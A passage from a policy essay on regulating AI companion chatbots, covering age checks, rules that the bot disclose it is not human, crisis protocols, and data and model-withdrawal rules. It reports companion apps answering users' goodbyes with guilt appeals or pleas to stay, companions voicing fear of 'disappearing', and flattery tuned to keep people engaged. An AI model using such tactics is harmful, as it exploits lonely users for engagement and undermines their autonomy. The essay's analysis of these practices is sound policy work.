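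If the software's average error is three years and its errors follow a bell curve centered on the true age, it will estimate that about 40% of people who are exactly 17 are 18 or older. A company can cut the share of 17-year-olds who pass to about 2% by admitting only people who look at least 25, but nearly 80% of 22-year-olds would then fail and have to prove their age in some other way. Most of these extra checks would fall on adults in their twenties, who are among the most likely to use AI for company.

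Predicting users' ages from their behavior doesn't require a selfie, but OpenAI's system misjudged about one user in ten. This error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the mistakes were children classed as adults and how many were adults classed as children, because the two mistakes cause different harms.

### What errors do to a million users

Suppose that a chatbot has a million users, that 10% of them are minors, and that its age check wrongly passes 10% of minors and wrongly blocks 5% of adults. Let *N* be the number of users, *m* the share who are minors, *a* the share of minors who pass and *b* the share of adults blocked. Then

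minors admitted = *N* × *m* × *a* = 1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 10,000

adults blocked = *N* × (1 − *m*) × *b* = 1,000,000 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 45,000.

The check keeps out 90,000 minors, but a third of the 135,000 people it blocks are adults. If only 2% of the users were minors, the same check would keep out 18,000 minors and block 49,000 adults. So an age check makes more sense for a product that attracts many children. A law that requires one for every chatbot, as the GUARD Act would, will cover many products where most of the people blocked are adults.

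Giving people a second method lets more adults through, but also more minors. If the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of those of the first, only 2,250 adults remain blocked, but 9,000 of the 90,000 minors who failed the first check pass the second, bringing the number of minors admitted to 19,000. New York has good reason to require companies to offer more than one method, since some adults have no identity document, but a determined 16-year-old will look for the weakest method.

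These sums leave out adults who refuse to be checked. If 10% of the adults would rather leave than show their face or an identity document, that is another 90,000 people, twice as many as the check blocks by mistake. The 10% is invented, but there is good reason to expect people with AI partners in particular to refuse. The woman who would not let Hill print her name, for example, is unlikely to send her passport to a companion AI company.

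### Privacy and free speech

Pew's polling found that 78% of adults want social media companies to verify users' ages, though only 66% of those under 30 do (Gottfried and Anderson, 2026, *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16*). Support for checks on AI services was lower in the Common Sense Media survey, at just over half. People may support age checks without having considered what happens to their selfies afterwards.

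That worry has some basis. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that hackers might have obtained pictures of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. A leak from a companion app could be worse, since it might link people's names to their sexual conversations. New York's law tries to prevent this by requiring companies to delete the information immediately after the check and to offer at least one method that either needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to the company. These are good rules, but users can't check whether a company has followed them. A cryptographic proof protects people better because the company never receives the document.

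In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a technology-policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) calls age verification and blanket bans ineffective ideas borrowed from social media, and recommends parental controls and narrower safeguards. Parental controls avoid identifying every adult, but they depend on a parent who knows about the child's account and has time to supervise it. A teenager who talks to a chatbot because nobody is at home is the least likely to have such a parent.

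In the United States, the free-speech objection is mainly constitutional. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check ages, reasoning that a state may keep sexual material from children even if this burdens adults somewhat. That decision should help laws against sexual chatbots for minors, but much less so laws against friendly ones. In 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, because children have free-speech rights and the state can't withhold ideas from them merely because it considers those ideas unsuitable.

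Defenders of the new laws can reply that a chatbot has no rights and that the laws regulate product design, like rules for car seats. In May 2025, a federal judge in Garcia's case declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at that early stage. But a teenager who wants to read the output also has rights. New York's bans on sexually explicit material and on encouraging suicide look fairly likely to survive a legal challenge. The ban on a chatbot giving its opinion to a 17-year-old who asked for it looks the most vulnerable, because it is hard to describe as anything except a restriction on what the 17-year-old may read. Civil-liberties groups have made a similar complaint about the breadth of the GUARD Act, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

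### A full ban or limits on features

A ban on companion apps is easy to understand and fairly easy to test, because an inspector can try to open an account as a 15-year-old. But it would miss much of what teenagers do with chatbots. In Pew's survey, 12% of teenagers had turned to chatbots for emotional support, while 9% used Character.AI for any purpose. Some of that 12% must have used another chatbot, probably ChatGPT, and many teenagers who lost access to Character.AI could switch to it.

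Extending the ban to general-purpose chatbots would close this gap, but teenagers would lose a lot, because they mostly use these chatbots for information and schoolwork. The Business Council argued that poorer pupils who use AI in place of a private tutor would lose the most. The council represents businesses that don't want the regulation, but Pew's finding that teenagers in poorer homes rely more heavily on chatbots for schoolwork supports its argument.

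Limits on features restrict the behavior wherever it happens, and they make mistakes in age checks less harmful. Under a full ban, the 45,000 adults in the invented case lose the product. Under limits on features, they get the teenagers' version until they prove their age, which for most of them means a duller chatbot. A company can therefore set a stricter threshold and admit fewer children to the adult version. Someone with an AI partner gains little from this, though. If Leo couldn't mention a relationship with Ayrin or remember what she told him yesterday, she would lose the partner she knew.

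Feature limits are hard to enforce. OpenAI's teen version of ChatGPT relies on such limits, and they failed in Common Sense Media's tests. To check them, a regulator would need to run thousands of test conversations and repeat them whenever the model changed. California's independent audits address this problem better than New York's public complaints website, since a child who enjoys a chatbot's flattery won't complain about it.

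On balance, the evidence favors limiting features for minors in general-purpose chatbots and barring minors only from products sold for sex or romance. The British plan comes closest, but it would need to cover emotional dependence as well as explicit material. New York's list covers emotional dependence, but would be better without the bans on opinions and on remembering a crisis.

### Sixteen or eighteen

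The polls don't show what age limit voters would choose. The 82% who wanted to keep minors off romantic chatbots were asked about under-16s, and some of them might let a 17-year-old decide.

An age limit of 18 for sexual material has the advantage of matching the usual rule for pornography. It would be odd in England, where a 16-year-old can legally have sex but would have to wait two years to have a sexual conversation with an AI companion. One important difference is that the AI companion belongs to a company with a financial interest in bringing the teenager back.

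The case for an age limit of 16 is stronger when the relationship isn't sexual. Robb and Mann found that 13- and 14-year-olds were more likely than older teenagers to trust a companion's advice, which is some evidence that the youngest need more protection. A 17-year-old may be a year away from living alone, and could benefit from learning to use these products while a parent is still nearby. But the boy whose mother wrote to Hochul was 16 when he died, so a rule protecting only under-16s would not have covered him. A handful of deaths can't show how the risk changes with age, and no study described here measures it.

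Many 16-year-olds have no driving license or credit card, so a limit of 16 would make companies rely more on guessing ages from faces. Lawmakers could set different rules for different ages instead of a single cutoff. The British government will switch off livestreaming and contact from strangers by default for 16- and 17-year-olds, rather than ending all protection at 16, and California's device signal already separates 13- to 15-year-olds from 16- and 17-year-olds. A state could use those brackets to ban sexual features for everyone under 18, ban simulated relationships for those under 16, and let 16- and 17-year-olds have a companion that remembers them if a parent agrees.

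## Rules that make a chatbot say it is not human

Lawmakers disagree about age limits, but all twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is an AI. This requirement costs companies little and takes nothing away from users. It can include a notice at the start of a conversation, reminders during long sessions and a ban on the chatbot claiming to be human.

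| Law | In force | Notice at the start | Reminders | Claiming to be human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 5, 2025 | Every user, at most once a day | Every three hours | No ban for adults |
| California, SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Known minors, and everyone if a reasonable person would be misled | Every three hours, for known minors only | No ban for adults |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2, 2026 | Every user, unless it is obvious | Recommended, with no set interval | The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI if asked |
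| Washington, HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | Every user | Every three hours, or every hour for minors | Banned for every user |

New York's rule is a single sentence in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025). It is separate from the state's newer ban on twelve features for minors. According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users can't sue.

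California started with almost the same rule. A July 2025 version of SB 243, as described by the California Assembly, would have required chatbots to notify every user at the start and every three hours. The final text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. Someone who has picked an avatar and typed in its personality would hardly be misled, so many companion apps may not have to notify adults. But the law doesn't explain how to apply the test, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) therefore suggests that companies may want to disclose anyway.

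The European rule also exempts chatbots that are obviously not human. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI companions among the systems covered, but a provider could still argue that nobody would mistake its app for a person. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says that neither a line in the terms of use nor a vague phrase such as "I am a digital assistant" counts as disclosure.

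A three-hour interval is long even for a heavy user. At 20 hours a week, Ayrin averaged just under three hours a day with Leo, so on a typical day she would have seen one notice and no reminders. In her 56-hour week she averaged eight hours a day, so if she had talked without a break, she would have seen a notice at the start and reminders after three and six hours. California's law doesn't define a "continuing" interaction, so a lunch break might restart the three-hour count.

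Washington requires more than a notice. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, even when a user asks, or otherwise contradicting the notice (Mayer Brown, 2026). This complicates role-play. If Leo mentions his drive home from work, that arguably contradicts the notice, although a court might decide that a fiction both sides understand does not. If Ayrin asks him mid-scene whether he is a real man, the chatbot must respond even though it may be unclear whether she wants to know or is playing.

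*Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes a narrower standard, under which an AI must say it is an AI when a user directly asks but may otherwise stay in character. In the researchers' tests, how often models disclosed this when asked varied substantially between providers and between modalities such as text and voice. A small company that builds its companion on someone else's model therefore can't assume the companion will answer honestly.

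### Correcting a mistake or interrupting a feeling

The usual argument for disclosure is that people who mistake a machine for a human will trust it too much, and that a notice corrects the mistake. The European Commission gives reasons of this kind: people should be able to make informed decisions, avoid relying too heavily on AI and adjust their trust. If this is how a notice works, then

average effect of a notice = share of people who are mistaken × effect of correcting one of them.

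This is a good argument for labeling a bot on a telephone helpline, where many callers may think they are talking to a person, but a poor one for companion apps, whose customers went looking for an AI. Ayrin wrote Leo's instructions herself, and the heavy users Manoli and colleagues interviewed were deeply attached to chatbots they knew were not human.

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York legislator Alex Bores offered a better argument. He accepted that people know they are talking to an AI, but thought they gradually start treating it like a human anyway, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". On this theory, a reminder can work even on people who already know they are talking to an AI. New York's and Washington's reminders for adults need something like this theory to justify them, while California's rule for adults needs only the first argument.

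Some people would not be put off by a reminder. In the Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project found that one in five people would rely on emotional support from AI even knowing that it isn't "genuine". Disclosure could still matter, because the other four-fifths may include people who would turn away from AI support if convinced that it wasn't genuine.

But the laws only require a chatbot to say that it is not human, which doesn't tell users whether its feelings are genuine. In the same surveys, 36% of respondents had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. A woman who thinks her companion is a machine with feelings can read that it is "artificially generated and not human" every three hours and agree. To change her mind, the notice would have to say that the companion feels nothing, and lawmakers may not want to put a disputed claim about consciousness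 into a compulsory label.

### What experiments have found

There is only thin, indirect evidence on whether it helps to remind users at set times that a chatbot is not human. Nobody seems to have published the most relevant experiment, which would give these reminders to some companion users and not to others, then compare their attachment, time spent and distress.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), the best of these studies, is about politics. In it, 1,500 British adults talked briefly to a chatbot that argued for a policy. A third saw no label. Another third saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout it, both marking the chatbot as AI. The rest saw the same card and banner along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

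People moved 12.6 points toward the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale without a label, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points with both the label and the instructions. The AI label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt toward the chatbot. People had noticed the label, since 98% remembered it afterwards. But 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, including those who saw no label. If 2% were mistaken and the label had completely stopped the chatbot from persuading them, the average shift would have fallen by only 0.02 × 12.6 = 0.25 points, too little for the experiment to detect.

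The result is strong evidence against the first theory when people already know they are talking to a chatbot. It hardly tests Bores's theory, because two to six exchanges are too few for anyone to start treating the chatbot as a human. An argument about policy also differs from a romance, in which the user wants to be moved.

The American part of *CompanionSim* varied how the chatbot talked. Participants found chatbots that described themselves as AI less likable and less competent, but the researchers reported no drop in how human the chatbots seemed or how much participants trusted them emotionally. These participants were probably unlike companion users, since they also reacted badly when a chatbot claimed to have a relationship with them, which many companion users want.

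In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents rated a chatbot with a warm, "relational" style and one with a "transparent" style. They found the transparent one less human (3.30 on average, against 4.03), though the effect was small. They also trusted it less and felt less close to it, but considered it about as helpful. The transparent style shaped the chatbot's replies throughout, so the study is better evidence for changing the replies themselves than for adding a notice every three hours, which it supports only weakly.

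A companion's other messages can also weaken the effect of a notice. One woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had a companion that constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. In a three-hour session, she might see dozens of these messages and only one reminder that it is software.

### Whether reminders could do harm

The public-health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in February 2026 that requiring chatbots to remind users they aren't human may backfire. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their paper. Laestadius said that reminding isolated people that their one source of support isn't human may make them "feel even more alone". Campos-Castillo added that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and that confiding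 deepens attachment, so a reminder could strengthen the bond. They warn that in the most extreme cases, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts, because someone may want to join the companion in its reality. They point to a young person who expressed that wish in a final message before dying by suicide.

Their paper is an opinion piece, and the evidence is indirect. The young person's message shows that such a wish can exist, but not that a reminder causes it. Some users also find it easier to keep in mind that their companion is a machine. One person Zhang and Xie interviewed had refused to correct her companion's replies because correcting them made the relationship feel less authentic. She enjoyed the product more once she regarded it as an AI.

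A case in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) supports both sides of the debate over these rules. A Reddit user had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion over more than a year, during a period of isolation and stress. After an update, the companion became less warm and started giving distancing replies. The user had always known it wasn't human but felt rejected and manipulated, grieved, and stopped using it. A lawmaker worried about emotional dependence could call this a success, despite the user's distress. However, the update changed the companion's whole manner, so the case is weak evidence of how users would react to a banner saying the chatbot is not human.

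The critics' argument also partly supports the lawmakers. If a reminder can hurt someone who already knows the chatbot isn't human, then drawing attention to a known fact can change how people feel, as Bores assumed. We don't yet know whether that change is mostly healthy or mostly painful, and it probably depends on the moment. Laestadius wants research on when companies should send reminders and when they should pause them. The New York and Washington laws leave little room for pausing because they set a maximum interval between reminders. A company could send a reminder early to avoid interrupting a painful conversation, but it couldn't delay one past the limit to let the conversation finish.

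Until someone runs the missing experiment, a notice at the start is easy to defend because it imposes almost no burden and may help the few people who are confused, such as someone with dementia. The case for repeated reminders to adults is much weaker. Companion companies could test these reminders quickly, since they have the users and already record how long people talk, and a state could require them to publish the results.

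### What users may not know

Users who know their companion is an AI may still be mistaken about the company behind it. The AI disclosures these four laws require don't cover how the company uses conversations, whether it may change the companion, how it tunes replies or how it makes money.

Disclosure could help most by telling people what happens to their data. If Campos-Castillo is right, people confide in a chatbot partly because they think it can't turn their school or workplace against them. That may be true of the model, but the company keeps a record that its staff may read and hackers may steal. The record may also pass to a new owner if the company fails, which is why 42 attorneys general moved to block a sale in Character.AI's bankruptcy. A notice that the companion isn't human doesn't correct the false sense of privacy and may strengthen it. A short message before the first intimate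 conversation could explain who can read the conversation, whether it will be used to train future models and how to delete it, which would give people information they can act on.

According to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), Utah's law on mental health chatbots requires a notice that the chatbot isn't human, and also protects users' privacy and limits advertising through the chatbot.

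Long-term users often know that a companion can change because it has happened to them, but newcomers may not. One man told Zhang and Xie that the system kept blocking his companion's messages and making them disappear, and that if she were a real girlfriend, it would be as if she had vanished without warning. In 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play, then restored it after an outcry. Zhang and Xie recommend notifying users of updates, which is practical because a company knows when it plans to replace a model. A week's warning would let people save their conversations or say goodbye, but it wouldn't prevent the loss. A company also can't fully predict how a new model will behave.

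A companion's tuning is harder to disclose than its instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could disclose their chatbot's purpose by quoting its instructions, because the purpose was written there. But a companion's agreeableness comes partly from training, so its instructions could look harmless while the model flatters everyone. The company would have to describe what it rewarded or tested for, such as whether it tried several versions of a character and kept the one people talked to longest. Not every company chooses characters this way, and one that does has a reason to be vague about it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend making disclosures of purpose binding and open to audit, since a company may write a misleading notice.

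The profit motive is sometimes obvious. After a few sentences, an "AI girlfriend" told the same man that she was attracted to him and wanted to take the next step, and he concluded that the aim was to get him to subscribe. He would have learned nothing from a notice that the company makes money from subscriptions. Someone who has used a free companion for months without wondering who pays for it might learn more. The Collective Intelligence Project found that far more people trust chatbots than trust the companies behind them, which suggests that many users don't connect the two.

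A specific notice would probably work better than a general one. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested messages such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" on people about to leave a chat. If a company had to add that it designed the message to keep the user there, it would probably be embarrassed enough to drop the message, so the rule would work even if users didn't read notices.

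### What the public objects to

Requiring a chatbot to say it is not human addresses the concern that it deceives people, but deception isn't the public's main complaint. Far more of the people surveyed by Eriksson and colleagues called AI romance unnatural than called it dishonest. Reminders that the chatbot is a machine will not reassure someone who thinks a man shouldn't be in love with one.

This may help explain why disclosure rules pass so easily, since they let lawmakers respond to public unease without deciding the divisive question of whether adults may have AI partners. It also means lawmakers shouldn't expect notices to make AI romance more acceptable, or treat widespread disapproval as evidence that users are being fooled. People in these relationships already hear from strangers that their partner isn't real, and a reminder every three hours may feel like another such comment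 rather than information.

Disclosure about the company fits public opinion better than a label saying the chatbot is an AI, because much of the public's distrust is of companies. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, while the AI label alone had no such effect. Companies are therefore likely to prefer the label, and a legislature that wants the more useful disclosure about the company will probably have to write the wording itself.

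## Rules on how companion apps treat adults

The twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared protect adults much less than they protect children. All twelve require companies to respond to users who mention suicide, and several forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals. But most of the limits on manipulation and sexual content apply only to minors. China's rules give adults much more protection, while the European Union has a broad ban on manipulation that is hard to apply to companion apps.

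| Rule | Trigger | What the company must do | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis protocol | The user expresses suicidal thoughts or a wish to self-harm | Refer them to a crisis service; in China, also contact someone they know if their life is clearly at risk | Scripted conversations from test accounts |
| Limits on manipulation | China: the user asks to leave, or the bot encourages dependence. EU: manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Let the user go and stop using the technique | Goodbyes from test accounts; the company's internal documents |
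| Ban on posing as a therapist | The bot presents itself as a mental health professional | Prevent the claim | Ask the bot |
| Data protection | The company stores or reuses conversations | Have a legal basis, explain the use, and get consent where the law requires it | Inspect the company's records |
| Sexual content | Explicit conversation | Keep minors out; in China, block pornographic content for everyone | Test accounts |

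### Crisis protocols

In most of the twelve states, a company can't offer a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help. In some states, the protocol must also cover eating disorders, severe emotional crises or violence toward others. Oregon requires "additional intervention" if someone keeps talking about dying after seeing the crisis line's number, and the company must design that intervention using clinical best practices. Hawaii requires evidence-based methods of measuring suicidal thoughts, but the other ten laws don't refer to clinical standards.

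China published its Interim Measures on human-like interactive AI on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that a company must contact a user's guardian or emergency contact if it detects a threat to the user's life. Companies therefore have to ask for a contact when people register.

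Whether this is wise depends on how often the software is wrong. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of planning or intending suicide. Suppose that a companion app has a million users and the same rate, and that its software detects 90% of the people in danger but also flags 1% of everyone else. If *p* is the share in danger, *s* the share of them detected and *f* the share of other people flagged, then

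share of alarms that are right = *p* × *s* ÷ [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*] = 1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) = 12%.

When the alarm only shows the user a crisis line's number, the 9,985 false alarms do little damage. If the alarm leads to a phone call to the user's mother, a false one could reveal a relationship the user had hidden from her, and people who fear such a call may stop telling the chatbot how they feel. A company could wait for stronger signs before calling anyone. With *s* at 60% and *f* at 0.1%, nearly half the calls would be justified, but nobody would be called for 600 of the 1,500 people in danger. It makes sense to show the number even when the signs are weak, to call only when they are strong, and to let adults decide whether to name a contact, though the most isolated users may have nobody to name.

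From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those reports won't show how many users needed a referral and didn't get one. Regulators could find out more by having clinicians write test conversations, some spread over several days.

### What trials have found

The best evidence that AI companions benefit adults covers the minutes after a conversation. In experiments published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The effect recurred each day for a week. But someone can feel better after every conversation without being any less lonely at the end of the month.

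Longer trials are less encouraging. In a study published in 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or with one of two styles of voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Those assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose freely, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. In every group, people who used it more were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable with other people. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, however, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. Every participant used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT left people better or worse off overall.

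The month-long experiments by Kirk and colleagues described earlier, which found no discernible benefit, involved about 3,500 people and varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship. Over time, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking AI less but grew more attached to it and more interested in future AI companionship. This pattern resembles how dependence develops, but it falls well short of showing that participants couldn't stop using the AI. A moderately relationship-seeking AI produced the most attachment, so making a very affectionate companion somewhat less affectionate might make it harder to give up.

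Most people in these trials hadn't sought out an AI partner, and those who have may benefit more or suffer more. Six of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed described past trauma, and eight volunteered that they were neurodivergent. Interviewees credited their companions with easing loneliness or helping them manage their emotions, and one called hers "the most healing" relationship of her life. These accounts are evidence of what people value, but we can't tell from interviews how the same people would have fared without a companion.

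### Pressure to stay

Evidence of manipulation is stronger than evidence of lasting harm. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas and colleagues) examined 1,200 real goodbyes from six popular apps. The apps answered more than a third of them with a manipulative reply, such as an appeal to guilt, a hint that the user would miss something, or role-play in which the character grabbed the user's arm. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The extra time may be short, because people normally do very little after saying goodbye. It came more from curiosity and anger than from enjoyment. One of the six apps never used these tactics, so a company can evidently sell a companion without them.

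Users don't always see such behavior as manipulation. Some of the people Lee and colleagues studied had companions that expressed reluctance to end a conversation or a fear of "disappearing". These users took this as a sign that the companion had a will of its own, and it often deepened the bond.

Article 19 of China's interim measures on human-like AI services requires a company to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and bars it from continuing the conversation to keep them there (City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). An inspector could test this by saying goodbye to an app 1,000 times. If 5% of the replies broke the rule, that estimate would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

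Other Chinese provisions are much vaguer. Companies may not please users so much that they induce dependence and damage the users' real relationships, and may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service. To enforce these rules, a regulator would have to know what the company intended and what happened in users' lives. Companies must file safety assessments when they launch a service and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 active ones a month. The assessments cover how long people use the service, which gives regulators some of the information they need. The final text also requires that, after every two hours of continuous use, users be reminded how long they have spent on the service. Latham & Watkins list this among the duties toward dependent users, but in City-Yuwa's translation it applies to everyone.

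The European Union's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation since February 2, 2025. The ban covers techniques that materially distort someone's behavior and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. DLA Piper (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that imitates a friend's or relative's voice to carry out a scam. A companion that begs someone to stay for ten more minutes is a less obvious case, because ten minutes is not a significant harm. A year of such evenings might be, but a regulator would have to show that the begging caused it. The company could also argue that it had only engaged in "lawful persuasion", which the ban doesn't cover (Inside Privacy, *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*).

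A related ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't on the list, although the ban might protect someone isolated by a disability. Breaking either ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the enforcement system highly fragmented.

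A more practical European rule may be coming. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). The proposal contains nearly twenty new obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and the European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on them. A companion's neediness is harder to switch off separately than endless scrolling because it is part of how the model talks, but a company could offer a setting that makes the companion say goodbye and stop.

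### Posing as a therapist

Some companion laws restrict claims to be a mental health professional, and Colorado's also covers claims to be a dietitian or an attorney. At least eight states have separate laws on mental health chatbots. These restrictions matter to companion apps such as Replika, which has let users cast their companion as a therapist as well as a friend or lover.

Inspectors can check whether a bot falsely claims professional qualifications by asking about them in many different ways. A ban stops these claims but doesn't improve the bot's advice. A bot that drops its professional title can still give the same advice as a "friend", and a lonely user may trust a friend more.

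A broader ban on AI therapy could do harm. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they designed for treatment. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either to use it for four weeks or to wait. Among users with depression, symptoms of depression fell by about half on average, much more than in the waiting group. This result is a reason to let a company make medical claims if it has tested them. It doesn't show that Replika works as a therapist, because staff monitored Therabot's conversations and could step in, which companion apps don't offer.

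### Italy's case against Replika

Italy acted against Replika through data protection law. On February 2, 2023, the country's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data (*Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*, 2025). Luka closed the app to everyone in Italy, including adults. In June the Garante suspended the order on six conditions, including a clearer privacy policy and an age gate.

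In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million for violations listed in EDPB's *AI*, a summary from the European data protection authorities' joint board. At the time of the 2023 order, Luka had not identified a legal basis for its use of data, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it did not check ages even though it claimed to exclude minors. Its later age checks were still deficient. The fine may not stand. Garante's *AI*, the press release of May 2025, notes a pending appeal, and in a separate case in March 2026, a Rome court upheld an appeal against the authority's 2024 decision on OpenAI (Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024)).

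Luka's defense shows why companion apps need specific rules on data. It told the Italian authority that it used people's reactions and snippets of their conversations to improve its model, after removing names and other identifiers. It also argued that users who volunteer sensitive information in a chat have given explicit consent. This argument is poor because someone who tells a companion about their sexuality has agreed to a conversation, not to every use the company may have for it. China requires separate consent before a company trains a model on sensitive conversations, and lets users copy and delete their chat records. Outsiders can't verify how a company handles this data, so regulators have to inspect its records. That can be slow, and the Italian investigation took more than two years.

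The case also affected sexual content, although none of the six conditions mentioned sex between adults and their chatbots. In March 2023 Luka said it had limited erotic conversations to users who were already active on February 1. It later promised that the Italian app would offer paying users romance but no sex. Adults in Italy lost access to sexual content because Luka wanted to satisfy a regulator that was mainly worried about data and children.

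China's ban on spreading pornographic content also applies to adults. That would suit people who find sexual chatbots immoral, but the trials don't support it, since none of them tested erotic use. A better rule for adults would keep explicit content off until the user turns it on. This would have helped the Nomi user whose companion introduced a fetish uninvited, and inspectors could check compliance using new accounts.

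### When a company withdraws a model

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, with little warning. Lee and colleagues found that about a third of the discussion they collected from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI was about model changes or ways of coping with them, though they gathered many of the posts in the months just after the switch. People described their companions as "lobotomized" or "censored". New safety responses also upset them, and one felt mocked for "oversharing". A few preferred the new model, including one who was glad their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

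These changes rarely ended the relationships of the people studied. Many had kept documents recording their companion's character and their history together, and some used these to recreate the companion, imperfectly, with another company's model. Participants found Claude kind but less spontaneous than GPT-4o, and some thought Grok talked like a "frat-boy".

In China, many people lost their AI companions around the time the new rules took effect. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days and never got to say goodbye. Other users uploaded their chat histories to different apps to try to bring their partners back.

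A notice period would have let Li say goodbye. China's rules require companies to announce a closure in advance where possible, but they don't set a minimum notice period or clearly cover a model change within a service that stays open. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice when it finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and many users still protested.

A right to export would help people rebuild a companion. The export should include the companion's replies, settings and saved memories as well as the user's own messages. European law gives people a right to move data they have "provided" to a company, which arguably leaves out what the companion wrote. Even a complete record can be hard to use. Li's record would have filled Ayrin's 2024 context window more than 20 times. Newer models can process much more, but a different model will respond differently to the same text.

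Lawmakers could go further and require companies to keep old models running. This would protect attachments best, but it could force a company to keep offering a model that flatters people or handles crises badly. Thirty days' notice and a full export, with an exception for urgent safety problems, would give users most of what a law can reasonably guarantee.

### Why Chinese companies closed services that were still legal

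China's rules don't prohibit romantic companions for adults, and they encourage companionship services for older people. The draft described in Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) banned simulating older users' relatives, but the final text dropped that ban. Yet ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all shut companion services. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) that the companies had suspended "AI agent features" in their chatbots Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao.

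The fines are too small to explain this. The maximum is about $30,000, and it applies only when someone's life or health has suffered. The authorities can also order a company to stop providing a service, which matters far more to a firm of that size. The scope of the rules may have contributed. Work assistants and educational bots are exempt only if they don't involve sustained emotional interaction, so removing companions from a general-purpose chatbot may be the simplest way to keep the rest of it outside the rules. ByteDance directed users to a separate app for AI characters, which fits this explanation.

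Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told the Associated Press that she suspected the government had a different motive for the rules, which was to increase births. The rules' stated aims are safety and users' rights, and they don't mention births, but they do forbid companies from making it a goal to replace social contact.

### Prohibition, duties or the market

The Italian order and the Chinese closures are the closest things so far to a ban for adults. Neither came with a study of how users fared afterwards, so we don't know whether losing their companions led people back to their friends or left them more alone. Some Chinese users did look for replacements. The trials don't show enough harm to justify a ban, particularly if the law should restrict adults only to protect others, though a ban might satisfy many of the American voters who disapprove of romantic chatbots.

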